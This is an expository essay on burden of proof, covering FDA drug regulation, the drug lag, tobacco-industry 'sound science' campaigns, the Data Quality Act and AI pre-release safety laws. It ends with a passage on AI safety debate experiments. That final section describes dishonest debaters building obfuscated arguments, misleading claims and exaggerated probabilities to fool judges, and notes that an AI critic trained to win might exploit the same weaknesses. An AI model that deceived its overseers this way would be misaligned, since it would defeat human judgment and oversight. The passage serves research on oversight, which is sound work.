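In medicine, a result may be hard to reproduce because very few patients are suitable. Timothy Ray Brown had HIV and leukemia. In 2007, doctors in Berlin treated his leukemia with a stem cell transplant from a donor with a rare mutation that makes cells resistant to HIV. The virus did not return after he stopped taking HIV drugs. The transplant was too dangerous to try on people who had HIV but no cancer, so several laboratories tested samples of Brown's blood and tissue instead. Some found faint traces of the virus, which may have been contamination, but none could grow it. In 2019, doctors in London reported a second patient whose HIV had not returned after a similar transplant.

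## Requiring drug makers to show safety and effectiveness before sale

American law puts the burden of proof on the drug maker. A drug stays off the market until the company has shown that it is safe and effective, even if it would have cured people in the meantime. Scientists can wait years to see whether a result holds up, but a regulator has to decide while patients are ill.

### How the burden moved to the maker

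In 1937, the S.E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Its chemists had dissolved the drug in a chemical related to antifreeze, and no law required them to test whether the mixture was poisonous. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children, according to *Promoting Safe and Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Until then, the FDA had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs already on sale. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

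This burden was fairly light. Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that an application took effect automatically unless the FDA rejected it within sixty days, so a claim stood if nobody answered it, as in the cat-or-dog game. The FDA also could not require evidence that a drug worked.

Companies could meanwhile give unapproved drugs to doctors for "research" with almost no supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative, reached American patients this way. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the market because she thought its maker had not tested it properly. But doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets and given them to about 20,000 patients, at least 624 of whom were pregnant. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. Worldwide, thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects, according to the Embryo Project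 Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The amendments ended automatic approval and gave the FDA control over experiments on people. They also applied to older drugs. In the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), a company fought to keep Lutrexin, which the FDA had approved in 1952, on the market under the new standard.

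Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, objected that the amendments would not have prevented a tragedy like thalidomide. They were right about the effectiveness requirement, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. But the new controls on experiments did address how American women had obtained the drug.

### What the applicant submits

A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a detailed plan for testing the drug on people, who must give their consent. If the FDA doesn't object, the company runs its trials, usually by randomly assigning similar patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison treatment (a placebo or an existing treatment). It then applies for permission to sell the drug for a particular use.

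FDA reviewers check whether the trials were sound, often by reanalyzing the data, and whether the benefits outweigh the side effects. They also review the label and the manufacturing. If the evidence falls short, the FDA refuses approval and tells the company what is missing. The company can run another trial, seek approval for a narrower use, ask for a hearing or give up.

Much of the evidence before 1962 consisted of testimonials from doctors. The 1962 standard is also a refusal rule, because it doesn't count testimonials as substantial evidence, however many there are and even if the doctors are right. Seidman gives as a reason that doctors can't learn much about a drug from experience without a large controlled experiment, because some patients would have recovered anyway, and most of what doctors read about a drug comes from the company that sells it.

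The new standard took a lot of paperwork to meet. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and 430 pages for another in 1958. Its 1968 application for the anesthetic ketamine had about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. Even so, a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that no trial he examined would pass if he applied the highest standards, so reviewers had to decide which flaws to tolerate.

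### Chemicals with and without a burden on the maker

US law on industrial chemicals shows how much the burden of proof matters when data are missing. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 chemicals that were already in use. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA also needed some evidence of risk before it could order a company to test a chemical, and that evidence was hard to get without tests. In about three decades, it required tests on roughly 200 of these chemicals and restricted five. Since Congress strengthened the law in 2016, the EPA has had to rule on a new chemical's safety before a company can sell it.

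The European Union's REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, follows the principle of "no data, no market." A company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical per year must register it and supply hazard data, with more tests required for larger quantities. For some of the most dangerous substances, the company must also get permission for each use. A company that does no research loses the right to sell its chemical, whereas under the 1976 law it could usually keep selling. This requirement achieves little unless someone checks the data, and at first the EU's chemicals agency had to examine only 5 percent of registrations closely. Many registrations turned out to lack required data, and the EU later raised the minimum to 20 percent.

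### The drug lag

Requiring proof before sale can deprive patients of effective drugs by delaying them or making them too expensive to develop. The pharmacologist William Wardell studied the delay by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

*Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) found that between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as became available only in the United States. Among drugs that reached both countries at different times, about twice as many reached Britain first as reached the United States first. The American delay became known as the *drug lag*.

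These counts don't show that Americans were worse off, because the missing drugs could have been useless or dangerous. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors. British doctors considered the drugs important, while most American doctors had never heard of them. In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag* (1974), he concluded that Britain had gained overall. New drugs had harmed more people there, but this was a tiny part of the harm done by all drugs. Econlib cites his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives because they could not get nitrazepam, a sleeping pill already on sale in Britain.

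In 1973, FDA officials told a Senate subcommittee that Americans were not missing any important drug "known to be safe and effective." Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, because the FDA considered a drug safe and effective only when the evidence met its own standard. A year later, the head of its drug bureau conceded that some foreign drugs were better and that any lag in important drugs was an inevitable result of the law. But the law was not the only cause. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, and several of its staff blamed one official who distrusted everything drug companies told him.

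Practolol, one of the missing drugs, shows why Wardell's comparison was difficult. This heart drug suited some patients with asthma who could not take the similar drug sold in the United States, and critics of the FDA cited it as an example of a drug Americans lacked. In the mid-1970s, British doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes and cause dangerous scarring in the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

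The lag persisted for years. According to *The drug lag* (1989), Britain was first to introduce 114 new drugs between 1977 and 1987, compared with 41 for the United States. By the 2000s, the United States was often ahead. *Availability of New Medicines in the US and Germany* (Blankart, Naci and Chandra, 2022) examined 599 approvals from 2004 to 2018 and found that 92 percent of the medicines were available in the United States and 80 percent in Germany. American companies still had to prove effectiveness, so that requirement doesn't make a long lag inevitable. European countries had adopted similar requirements, and a 1992 law had let the FDA collect fees from companies in return for meeting review deadlines.

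### How many drugs never appeared?

A comparison between countries misses drugs that nobody developed. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many there were. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how the number of new drugs responded to growing demand for medicine, then predicted how many would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year, but only 16 appeared (Mulligan 2021, *Peltzman Revisited*).

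Losing 25 drugs a year would do little harm if none of them worked. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. He compared demand soon after a drug's introduction with demand four years later and found little difference. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He put the net loss as equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

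Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman had blamed the amendments for the entire gap between the number of new drugs he predicted and the actual number. Companies may also have run out of easy discoveries, thalidomide had made doctors and manufacturers more cautious, and better safety tests cost more.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate these causes, most of which should have affected both countries. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If Britain's decline shows what would have happened anyway, something specific to the United States made each new drug about 2.1 times as expensive (5.9/2.8). Their more detailed estimates ranged from 1.8 to 2.3. These may be too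 low, because Britain had also tightened its rules and British companies wanted to sell in America. Regulation therefore probably reduced innovation, though it doesn't explain the whole decline.

Whether patients lost much depends on the value of the missing drugs, which Peltzman measured by sales. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson attacked this method and cited a popular drug that experts thought doctors should hardly ever prescribe. If doctors can't tell from experience whether a drug works, one that doesn't may still sell steadily.

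Peltzman had also consulted ratings by three groups of experts, which suggested that fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. The FDA's review of products approved between 1938 and 1962 found a much higher share, classifying 1,051 of 3,443 products as not effective by 1984. But the review included many combinations of older drugs, while Peltzman had studied new chemical compounds. Some of the rejected products may also have worked without anyone having proved it.

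### Why harm from delay is hard to see

When an approved drug injures someone, the victim has a name, a prescription and perhaps a photograph to show a congressional committee. Suppose an effective drug would save 1,000 of the 10,000 people who die each year from some disease, but it arrives two years late. 2,000 people die because of the delay, but nobody can say which of the 20,000 who died would have survived, and their families may never learn that the drug existed.

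Seidman compares this to how people spend almost without limit to rescue a trapped miner but much less per life on making mines safer. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find any congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticized approvals were too frequent to count. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to demand more evidence than patients would want. But drug companies push the other way, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told the Senate that they applied far stronger pressure than consumer groups did.

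When a refusal rule wrongly rejects a drug, the mistake is also hard to detect. Once a drug is on sale, millions of people may take it, which can reveal its dangers, but few people take a rejected drug, so there is little chance to discover that it would have helped.

### Matching the standard to the disease

Drug trials usually allow at most a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that a limit of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer would minimize the total harm to patients.

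An earlier version of the paper, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), shows how the calculation works. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which they rate at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is perfect health and 1 is death. Rejecting an effective drug leaves each patient with the harm of the disease, which they estimate from deaths and disability at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assume that half of all candidate drugs work. They also count harm during the trial, since a larger trial exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and makes everyone else wait longer if the drug works.

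A trial compares patients who take the drug with patients who don't. The regulator approves the drug if the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference), is above some cutoff. Let d be the difference to expect from an effective drug. For a trial of a given size, the assumptions imply that the best cutoff is

d/2 + ln(harm of a false approval / harm of a false rejection) / d.

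If both mistakes are equally harmful, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff is halfway between the results expected from a useless drug and from an effective one. If rejecting an effective drug is the worse mistake, the cutoff is lower.

- **Pancreatic cancer.** The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group, which makes d about 2.83. The cutoff is 1.42 + ln(0.07/0.71)/2.83, or about 0.6. A useless drug would pass by luck about 28 percent of the time.
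- **Prostate cancer.** So many men have the disease that a larger trial is worthwhile, with 2,414 patients in each group, and d is about 4.34. The cutoff is 2.17 + ln(0.07/0.05)/4.34, or about 2.25. A useless drug would pass about 1.2 percent of the time.

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer, half of them effective, if each had a trial with 1,027 patients per group.

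| | Usual limit of 2.5% | Calculated limit of 27.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 13 | 139 |
| Effective drugs rejected | 96 | 6 |
| Share of approved drugs that work | 97% | 78% |

With these ratings, mistaken decisions do only about a fifth as much harm under the higher limit, even though it lets through more than ten times as many useless drugs.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The model assumes that rejecting an effective drug harms patients by the full severity of the disease, even though the drug being modeled has only a small effect. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the best limit for a trial of the same size would fall from 28 percent to about 8 percent. If one candidate in ten worked, instead of half, it would fall to about 9 percent. With both changes it would be about 1.4 percent, stricter than the usual limit. The opinion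 article *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the pancreatic cancer figures as evidence that regulatory delay kills people, and treats them as more certain than they are.

The model also treats the pool of candidate drugs as fixed. If the FDA approved more than a quarter of useless drugs for a disease, companies would have a reason to test weaker candidates. Kaplow thought a burden of proof should take this kind of response into account. Still, the calculation is a strong argument against using one limit for every disease.

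### Approval with conditions

A regulator has options between banning a drug and letting every doctor prescribe it. In the 1970s, Wardell suggested releasing new drugs early to doctors who could monitor patients closely. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits proposed a similar "conditional release" for drugs that were reasonably safe but whose effectiveness was still uncertain.

The FDA created a different compromise, *accelerated approval*, in 1992, after AIDS activists had made the victims of delay much more visible. A company developing a drug for a serious disease can win approval by showing that the drug improves a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as tumor size, rather than waiting to see whether patients live longer. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they fail.

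Accelerated approval reduces the harm from delay, but it weakens the company's incentive to finish the proof, because the company can already sell the drug. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can require companies to start the confirming trial before it grants approval, and it can withdraw failed drugs more quickly.

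In 2025 and 2026, the FDA also changed how it judges evidence. In September 2025, it announced that one well-controlled study with strong supporting evidence could be enough for some very rare genetic diseases. In November, it described a way to approve treatments tailored to one or a few patients if there was a clear biological reason they should work. It would keep collecting evidence after approval.

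In February 2026, the FDA's leaders said that the default requirement for new drugs would become one major trial with supporting evidence, instead of two major trials. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA had already approved many drugs this way. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial, it would pass a single trial once in 40 times and two trials once in 1,600. But if an effective drug has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial, requiring two raises the chance of rejecting it from 10 percent to 19 percent. How much protection patients lose will depend on how good the supporting evidence is.

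In January 2026, the FDA also issued draft guidance on *Bayesian* trials, in which researchers combine new results with what they already knew. For example, a trial in children could build on results from adults and might need fewer patients. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) praises the FDA for treating what was known before the study as information rather than subjective belief. A company could choose only the earlier results that favor its drug, so reviewers need to examine that choice as carefully as the trial itself.

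### Proof of safety before releasing an AI system

Some lawmakers want AI developers to carry a similar burden, but two prominent laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Neither law makes these developers wait for a regulator to accept proof that a model is safe. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but the state would have had to prove a violation in court, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In September 2025, Senators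 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill that is closer to the drug model, because it would bar companies from deploying advanced AI systems unless they took part in a government testing program. Any such rule would need a workable standard of proof. Drug companies know roughly what kind of trial will satisfy the FDA, but AI developers have no agreed test for showing that an advanced system is safe.

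## Demands for proof used to delay regulation

A drug company can't sell a new drug until it has proved that the drug is safe and effective, so it wants the question settled. For many other products, the regulator has the burden of proof, and sales continue until someone shows that the product does harm. The seller of such a product earns money while the question stays open, and can keep it open by asking for better evidence.

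Aspirin makers used demands for proof to delay regulation in the early 1980s, after several studies had linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. The companies found fault with the studies, called for more reliable ones, and paid for a public service announcement saying nobody had proved that any medication caused the disease. Warning labels became mandatory only in 1986. As parents stopped giving children aspirin, reported American cases fell from a peak of 555 a year to 36 or fewer.

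### Second-hand smoke

The tobacco industry went further and tried to change what counts as proof. In December 1992, the EPA's *Respiratory Health Effects of Passive Smoking* concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer and kills about 3,000 nonsmoking American adults a year.

EPA's *Setting the Record Straight* (1994) describes 30 studies from eight countries that compared women who had never smoked but whose husbands did with women who had never smoked and whose husbands didn't either. In 24 of the studies, the wives of smokers had more lung cancer. If second-hand smoke had no effect, each study would have been about as likely to find a decrease as an increase, and 24 or more increases would occur by chance about once in 1,400 tries. All 17 studies that looked separately at the most heavily exposed women found a higher risk among them.

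Critics replied, correctly, that none of the 11 American studies had found a statistically significant increase overall. But seven of the studies had fewer than 45 cancer cases each, too few to detect a modest effect reliably. Like the trial judge in *Milward*, the critics required each study to prove the whole claim by itself.

Philip Morris (1994) asked in a newspaper advertisement why the EPA had left out a large American study that found no significant overall link between secondhand smoke and lung cancer. The answer is longer than the question. The study had appeared after the EPA's cutoff date for new research. It did find more lung cancer among the women whose husbands smoked most, and three other new studies also supported the EPA's conclusion.

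Philip Morris also worked through The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), which was supposed to look like an independent movement of scientists and policymakers. APCO Associates, the public relations firm that organized it, wrote privately in its *Revised Plan for the Public Launching of TASSC (Through 1993)* (1993) that the campaign should prepare the public for an effort to "assist Philip Morris with its issues nationally and in target states." The firm proposed to start outside Washington and New York because it expected reporters elsewhere to challenge the message less. It offered a six-city version for $74,700.

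### Why second-hand smoke could never pass

Discrediting one report would not have stopped later reports from reaching the same conclusion. In *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"* (2001), Ong and Glantz used the tobacco industry's internal documents to show how Philip Morris also promoted standards that would have ruled out that conclusion in advance. The company adapted a chemical industry proposal called "Good Epidemiology Practices." Seminars on it took place in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China between 1994 and 2000. They looked independent, but Philip Morris was connected to all of them, according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001).

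As part of the campaign, the industry wanted regulators to disregard any study that did not find a *relative risk* above 2, meaning that the risk among exposed people was more than twice the risk among unexposed people. Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, put the relative risk from second-hand smoke at about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease. They report that the industry tried and failed to write this threshold into European Union rules.

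More research could not have helped the claim about second-hand smoke meet this standard. Suppose the true relative risk is 1.2. A small study, whose result would usually fall between 0.45 and 3.2, has about a 15 percent chance of reporting a figure above 2. A study large enough that its result would usually fall between 1.03 and 1.4 has practically no chance. Better evidence would therefore make the claim more certain to fail, and the few studies that passed would be small ones that overestimated the risk.

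The threshold also has little to do with how many people an exposure kills. Suppose lung cancer kills 10 in every 100,000 unexposed nonsmokers each year. If 5 million nonsmokers breathe smoke that multiplies their risk by 1.2, the smoke kills 100 of them a year. If 1,000 nonsmoking factory workers breathe a chemical that triples their risk, the chemical kills one of them every five years. A regulator who followed the industry's rule could act on the chemical but not on the smoke.

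Courts have a better reason to ask for a relative risk above 2, as Judge Kozinski did in the Bendectin case, because someone who sues must show that the product probably caused their own illness. But a regulator has to decide whether the smoke causes cancer and, if so, how much.

Three decades of further research have not brought the estimated relative risk near 2. *Health effects associated with exposure to secondhand smoke* (Flor, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) combined 104 lung cancer studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.37. Allowing for differences between studies, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.94 to 1.99, so even the top of the range would not meet a threshold of 2. *Lung cancer in never-smoking females* describes a meta-analysis that found relative risks of 1.13 in Western studies and 1.33 in Asian ones.

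There is a reasonable argument for distrusting small relative risks. Some women who say they have never smoked are former smokers, and smokers tend to marry smokers, so these women's cancers would make their husbands' smoke look harmful even if it wasn't. A bias like this might raise a relative risk from 1 to 1.2, but it could hardly raise it to 10. Flor and colleagues rate the evidence linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer as weak, though they consider its overall harm beyond dispute.

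But researchers can investigate such biases. The EPA examined six other possible explanations for the extra cancers, including diet, and found none of them likely. The link also appeared in Japan, where people ate little fat, and risk rose with exposure. Applying a fixed threshold of 2 means disregarding this evidence.

The EPA's own conduct was also open to criticism. *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research* cites a 1998 ruling in which a federal judge, William Osteen, threw out the agency's lung cancer findings. He complained that the agency had stressed either the similarities or the differences between second-hand smoke and the smoke that smokers inhale, depending on which helped its case. An appeals court overturned his ruling in 2002 because the report was not an action that a company could challenge in court. It did not decide whether he was right about the science.

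### The Data Quality Act

Industry had more success in the United States with a law that lets people challenge the government's information. Congress passed the Data Quality Act in December 2000 as Section 515 of a large spending bill, as *The Information Quality Act* (Copeland and Simpson, 2004) explains. Congress held no hearings on the provision. Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official who headed the industry-funded Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, took credit for the law. Legg and colleagues call Philip Morris the driving force behind it.

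The Act told the White House budget office to issue guidelines on the quality of information that federal agencies publish. The guidelines generally require that other researchers be able to reproduce influential scientific results. Anyone affected by a mistake can ask the agency to correct it, and can appeal within the agency if it refuses.

Some requests are the kind such a law should encourage. Center for Effective Government's *Docket of Data Quality Petitions* lists one from October 2002 in which the petitioner told the patent office that it had posted the wrong text for a patent. The office replied within two months. In 2005, after one of its biologists and an environmental group filed a complaint, the Fish and Wildlife Service admitted that it had relied on flawed research about the habitat of the endangered Florida panther.

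But The Washington Post found 39 requests in the first 20 months that could have had a broad effect on policy, and companies and their trade groups had filed 32 of them. The Center for Progressive Regulation, a group of scholars critical of the Act, accused petitioners of routinely using it to delay rules that were already overdue. The budget office disagreed, reporting that the requests had not noticeably slowed rulemaking.

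One such request concerned atrazine, a widely used weedkiller. In April 2002, an EPA assessment linked atrazine to *endocrine effects* (disruption of hormones) in wildlife. That November, the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, joined by the Kansas Corn Growers Association and a group called the Triazine Network, filed a *Data Quality Act Request for Correction* (2002) asking the agency to correct that claim. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Data Quality's First Test*, the petitioners relied on the government's own policy that researchers should validate their tests.

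No officially validated tests for endocrine effects existed. Congress had told the EPA in 1996 to develop a screening program, but the agency did not order companies to begin screening until 2009. If the EPA could not mention these effects without a validated test, it would have to leave them out for years, whether or not atrazine was harmful. In 2003 the agency allowed atrazine sales to continue, explaining that hormone disruption was not yet a legitimate basis for regulation because the agency had no accepted way to measure it.

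The petition may not have caused that decision, since the EPA's scientific advisers also thought the evidence incomplete. The petitioners may have been right about atrazine, too. In 2007 the EPA concluded from large new experiments, paid for by the manufacturer Syngenta, that atrazine did not affect the sexual development of frogs. Tyrone Hayes, a biologist whose experiments had found the opposite, rejected that conclusion. Still, running new experiments was a better response to doubts about the earlier ones than leaving those doubts unanswered.

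The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness kept filing requests. Its *NTP — Atrazine* (2004) asked another agency to correct information about atrazine. In a December letter to Tozzi, the EPA (2019) declined to consider another complaint about the chemical under its correction procedure.

Petitioners have had little success challenging such refusals in court. The Salt Institute, a trade association, sued for the data from a government-funded trial that had linked salt to high blood pressure. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2006 because the Act requires the budget office to write guidelines but gives no one else a legal right to have information corrected. In a later case described by the Center for Progressive Reform, *Prime Time v. Vilsack*, a company complained that the Agriculture Department had ignored its request. The company lost on that point too, though Tozzi's group argued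 that the ruling did not rule out other suits. In 2015 the same court noted that almost every court to consider the question had found no enforceable right. An agency can therefore usually refuse a weak request without a court fight, though it still has to spend time answering.

### The Six Cities study and confidential records

A demand for data is harder to dismiss than a demand for a relative risk above 2, because checking data catches mistakes. The Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, it found that people in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the cities, died at a rate 26 percent higher than people in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. That relative risk of 1.26 would also have failed the tobacco industry's test.

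In 1997 the EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society to set limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other pollutants small enough to reach deep into the lungs. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because its researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and a person's town, age and date of death can be enough to identify them.

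The critics had a strong case. The new limits would cost companies billions of dollars, and those companies could not check the main evidence for the limits. The critics could also point out how often published findings fail when other researchers check them.

As a compromise, Harvard gave the data to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry both fund. The institute chose outside researchers who had not worked on the study. They checked the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, repeated the analysis and then tried other methods. In 2000 they reported a relative risk of 1.28, almost the same as the original. They also found that the risk was greater for people with less education.

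The reanalysis tested the claim thoroughly without publishing anyone's medical records, but opponents of the EPA's rules kept calling the studies "secret science." In 2018 the agency proposed to base major rules only on studies whose data were available for others to check. The milder final version, issued in January 2021, gave such studies more weight, accepted restricted access to confidential data in some cases, and let the head of the agency grant exemptions.

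Defenders said that the rule merely asked for transparent, reproducible science. Critics, including a WordDisk writer, objected that it would make the EPA ignore or downplay some of the best health research, because so much of it depends on confidential patient records. Researchers could not easily get permission to release the records from older studies. In the Six Cities study, for example, more than 1,400 participants had died by the time it ended.

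A federal court in Montana struck down the rule within weeks, without deciding who was right about the science. The EPA had issued the rule under its authority to manage its internal affairs, which did not cover a rule with such important effects on regulation. By then the Biden administration was in office, and the EPA asked the court to vacate the rule.

### The "gold standard" order

President Trump returned to the issue in May 2025 with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It cites falling public trust in scientists, falsified data and a "reproducibility crisis." It calls for research that is reproducible, transparent, open about uncertainty and free of conflicts of interest, among other qualities. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* welcomed the order as a major change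 in policy.

Few scientists would object to these aims. The order's text, as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), lists data transparency as one factor to consider, along with study design, peer review and replicability. It does not directly ban studies based on confidential records.

Most of the dispute concerns who applies the standard. The order lets political appointees decide whether an agency's scientists have violated it. It also revokes Biden-era policies that, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2025), aimed to reduce political interference in research. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) presents the order as a way to base decisions on the most credible and impartial evidence. Gehrke and Pacenza's *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression* (2026)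 accuses agencies of using the order to justify removing scientific information from public view and casting doubt on established findings.

A change that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made to its website in November 2025 supports their complaint. The agency wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. A government spokesman described the change as reflecting "gold standard" science. But no study can rule out every possible effect. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children estimated that the risk of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was between 15 percent lower and 2 percent higher than without it. A larger study would narrow that range but would not reduce it to exactly zero.

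Refusing to count an uncertain number can also distort a decision. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, saying that its earlier estimates had suggested more precision than it had. It still counted the companies' costs. This in effect values the health benefits at zero, which the Six Cities study and its reanalysis give good reason to reject.

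### Telling a fair demand from an obstructive one

A demand for proof is fair if true claims of the same kind can usually meet it. Failing to meet it is then evidence against a claim, as with the easier subject in the earlier table of supported and unsupported claims. If true and false claims fail equally often, failure isn't evidence either way. Large studies of second-hand smoke and of a harmless vapor would both find relative risks below 2, so the industry's threshold could not be used to distinguish them. A study with honest data could, however, pass the kind of reanalysis that Harvard accepted.

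A fair demand for proof also applies to both sides. Legg and colleagues quote the researchers Egilman and Billings, who observed that companies ask for animal studies when the evidence of cancer comes from people, and for human studies when it comes from animals. Before it campaigned for "sound science," Philip Morris shut down its own research on nicotine addiction in rats and told the lead scientist not to publish it. Similarly, the day before the gold standard order, the administration released a report on children's health that cited several studies that did not exist.

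An industry can gain from keeping a question unsettled if that delays a costly rule. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $50 million a year, and a request for correction costs $100,000 to prepare. If the request has just a 1 percent chance of delaying the rule by a year, it is worth $500,000 to the industry on average, so filing it makes sense even if it will almost certainly fail. A drug company waiting for approval has the opposite incentive, because delay costs it sales. An industry's demand for proof can still be honest, since agencies can also benefit from vague evidence that nobody is able to challenge. But the incentive to delay is a reason to have objectors state what evidence would satisfy them before anyone collects it.

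Finally, it matters whether objecting takes less work than answering. Philip Morris could ask about a missing study in a sentence, and the EPA needed a paragraph to reply. With a thousand such questions, an opponent could exhaust any agency without finding a mistake. A debate judge who holds every unanswered question against the arguer would give a dishonest debater the same opportunity, and an AI critic trained to win might learn to use it. One safeguard is to make the objector name a specific mistake and lose if it isn't there. In the debate about prime numbers, Bob had to say which half of Alice's count was false rather than simply demand more proof of her total.

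## Why a debate judge cannot dismiss an argument for looking too complicated

Making an objector name a specific mistake protects an honest arguer from endless questions, but it assumes that an honest objector can find the mistake when there is one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in December 2020 that this assumption often fails. In debates about physics, a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, with a flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano saw no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones by how they looked.

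### Physics puzzles and untrained judges

The researchers had people play the part of the AI systems and try to win by any means the rules allowed. When a dishonest player found a trick that worked, the researchers changed the rules. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes asked for volunteers "very good at argumentation and deception" to debate against trained honest debaters.

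The judges were online workers who knew much less physics than the debaters and had five minutes to judge the final round. To qualify, they had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. These questions selected people who could follow an argument but could not solve the puzzle themselves.

At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked. When the honest debater pointed out a flaw, the dishonest one would pretend the criticism was about something else, or claim that the honest debater's argument was flawed too. Careful reading doesn't solve this problem. As Barnes told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021, someone who hears two physicists accuse each other of mistakes on an unfamiliar subject has no way to know which accusation to pursue.

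The debaters usually know where the flaw is, so the new rules let them choose which claim to debate next. Each debater had to list the claims that supported their answer, and the other could object to any of them. One disputed claim went forward to the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the claim. An honest debater who knew where the flaw was would regain those points by winning, while a dishonest one who kept steering the debate toward sound claims would not. The deduction also stopped dishonest debaters from forcing a draw by raising the same question forever.

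Another trick was to make claims that were each true but misleading together. In response, the researchers let debaters argue about whether the claims supported the answer.

The researchers also had to change how they scored probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent, and the dishonest one says 99.99 percent. Such claims turn out to be true about 98 times in 100, and each time the exaggeration looks better. The researchers therefore scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favored one stated probability over the other. This can be measured with the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, and falls about 8.6 points behind over 100 such claims.

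### Questioning a saved copy

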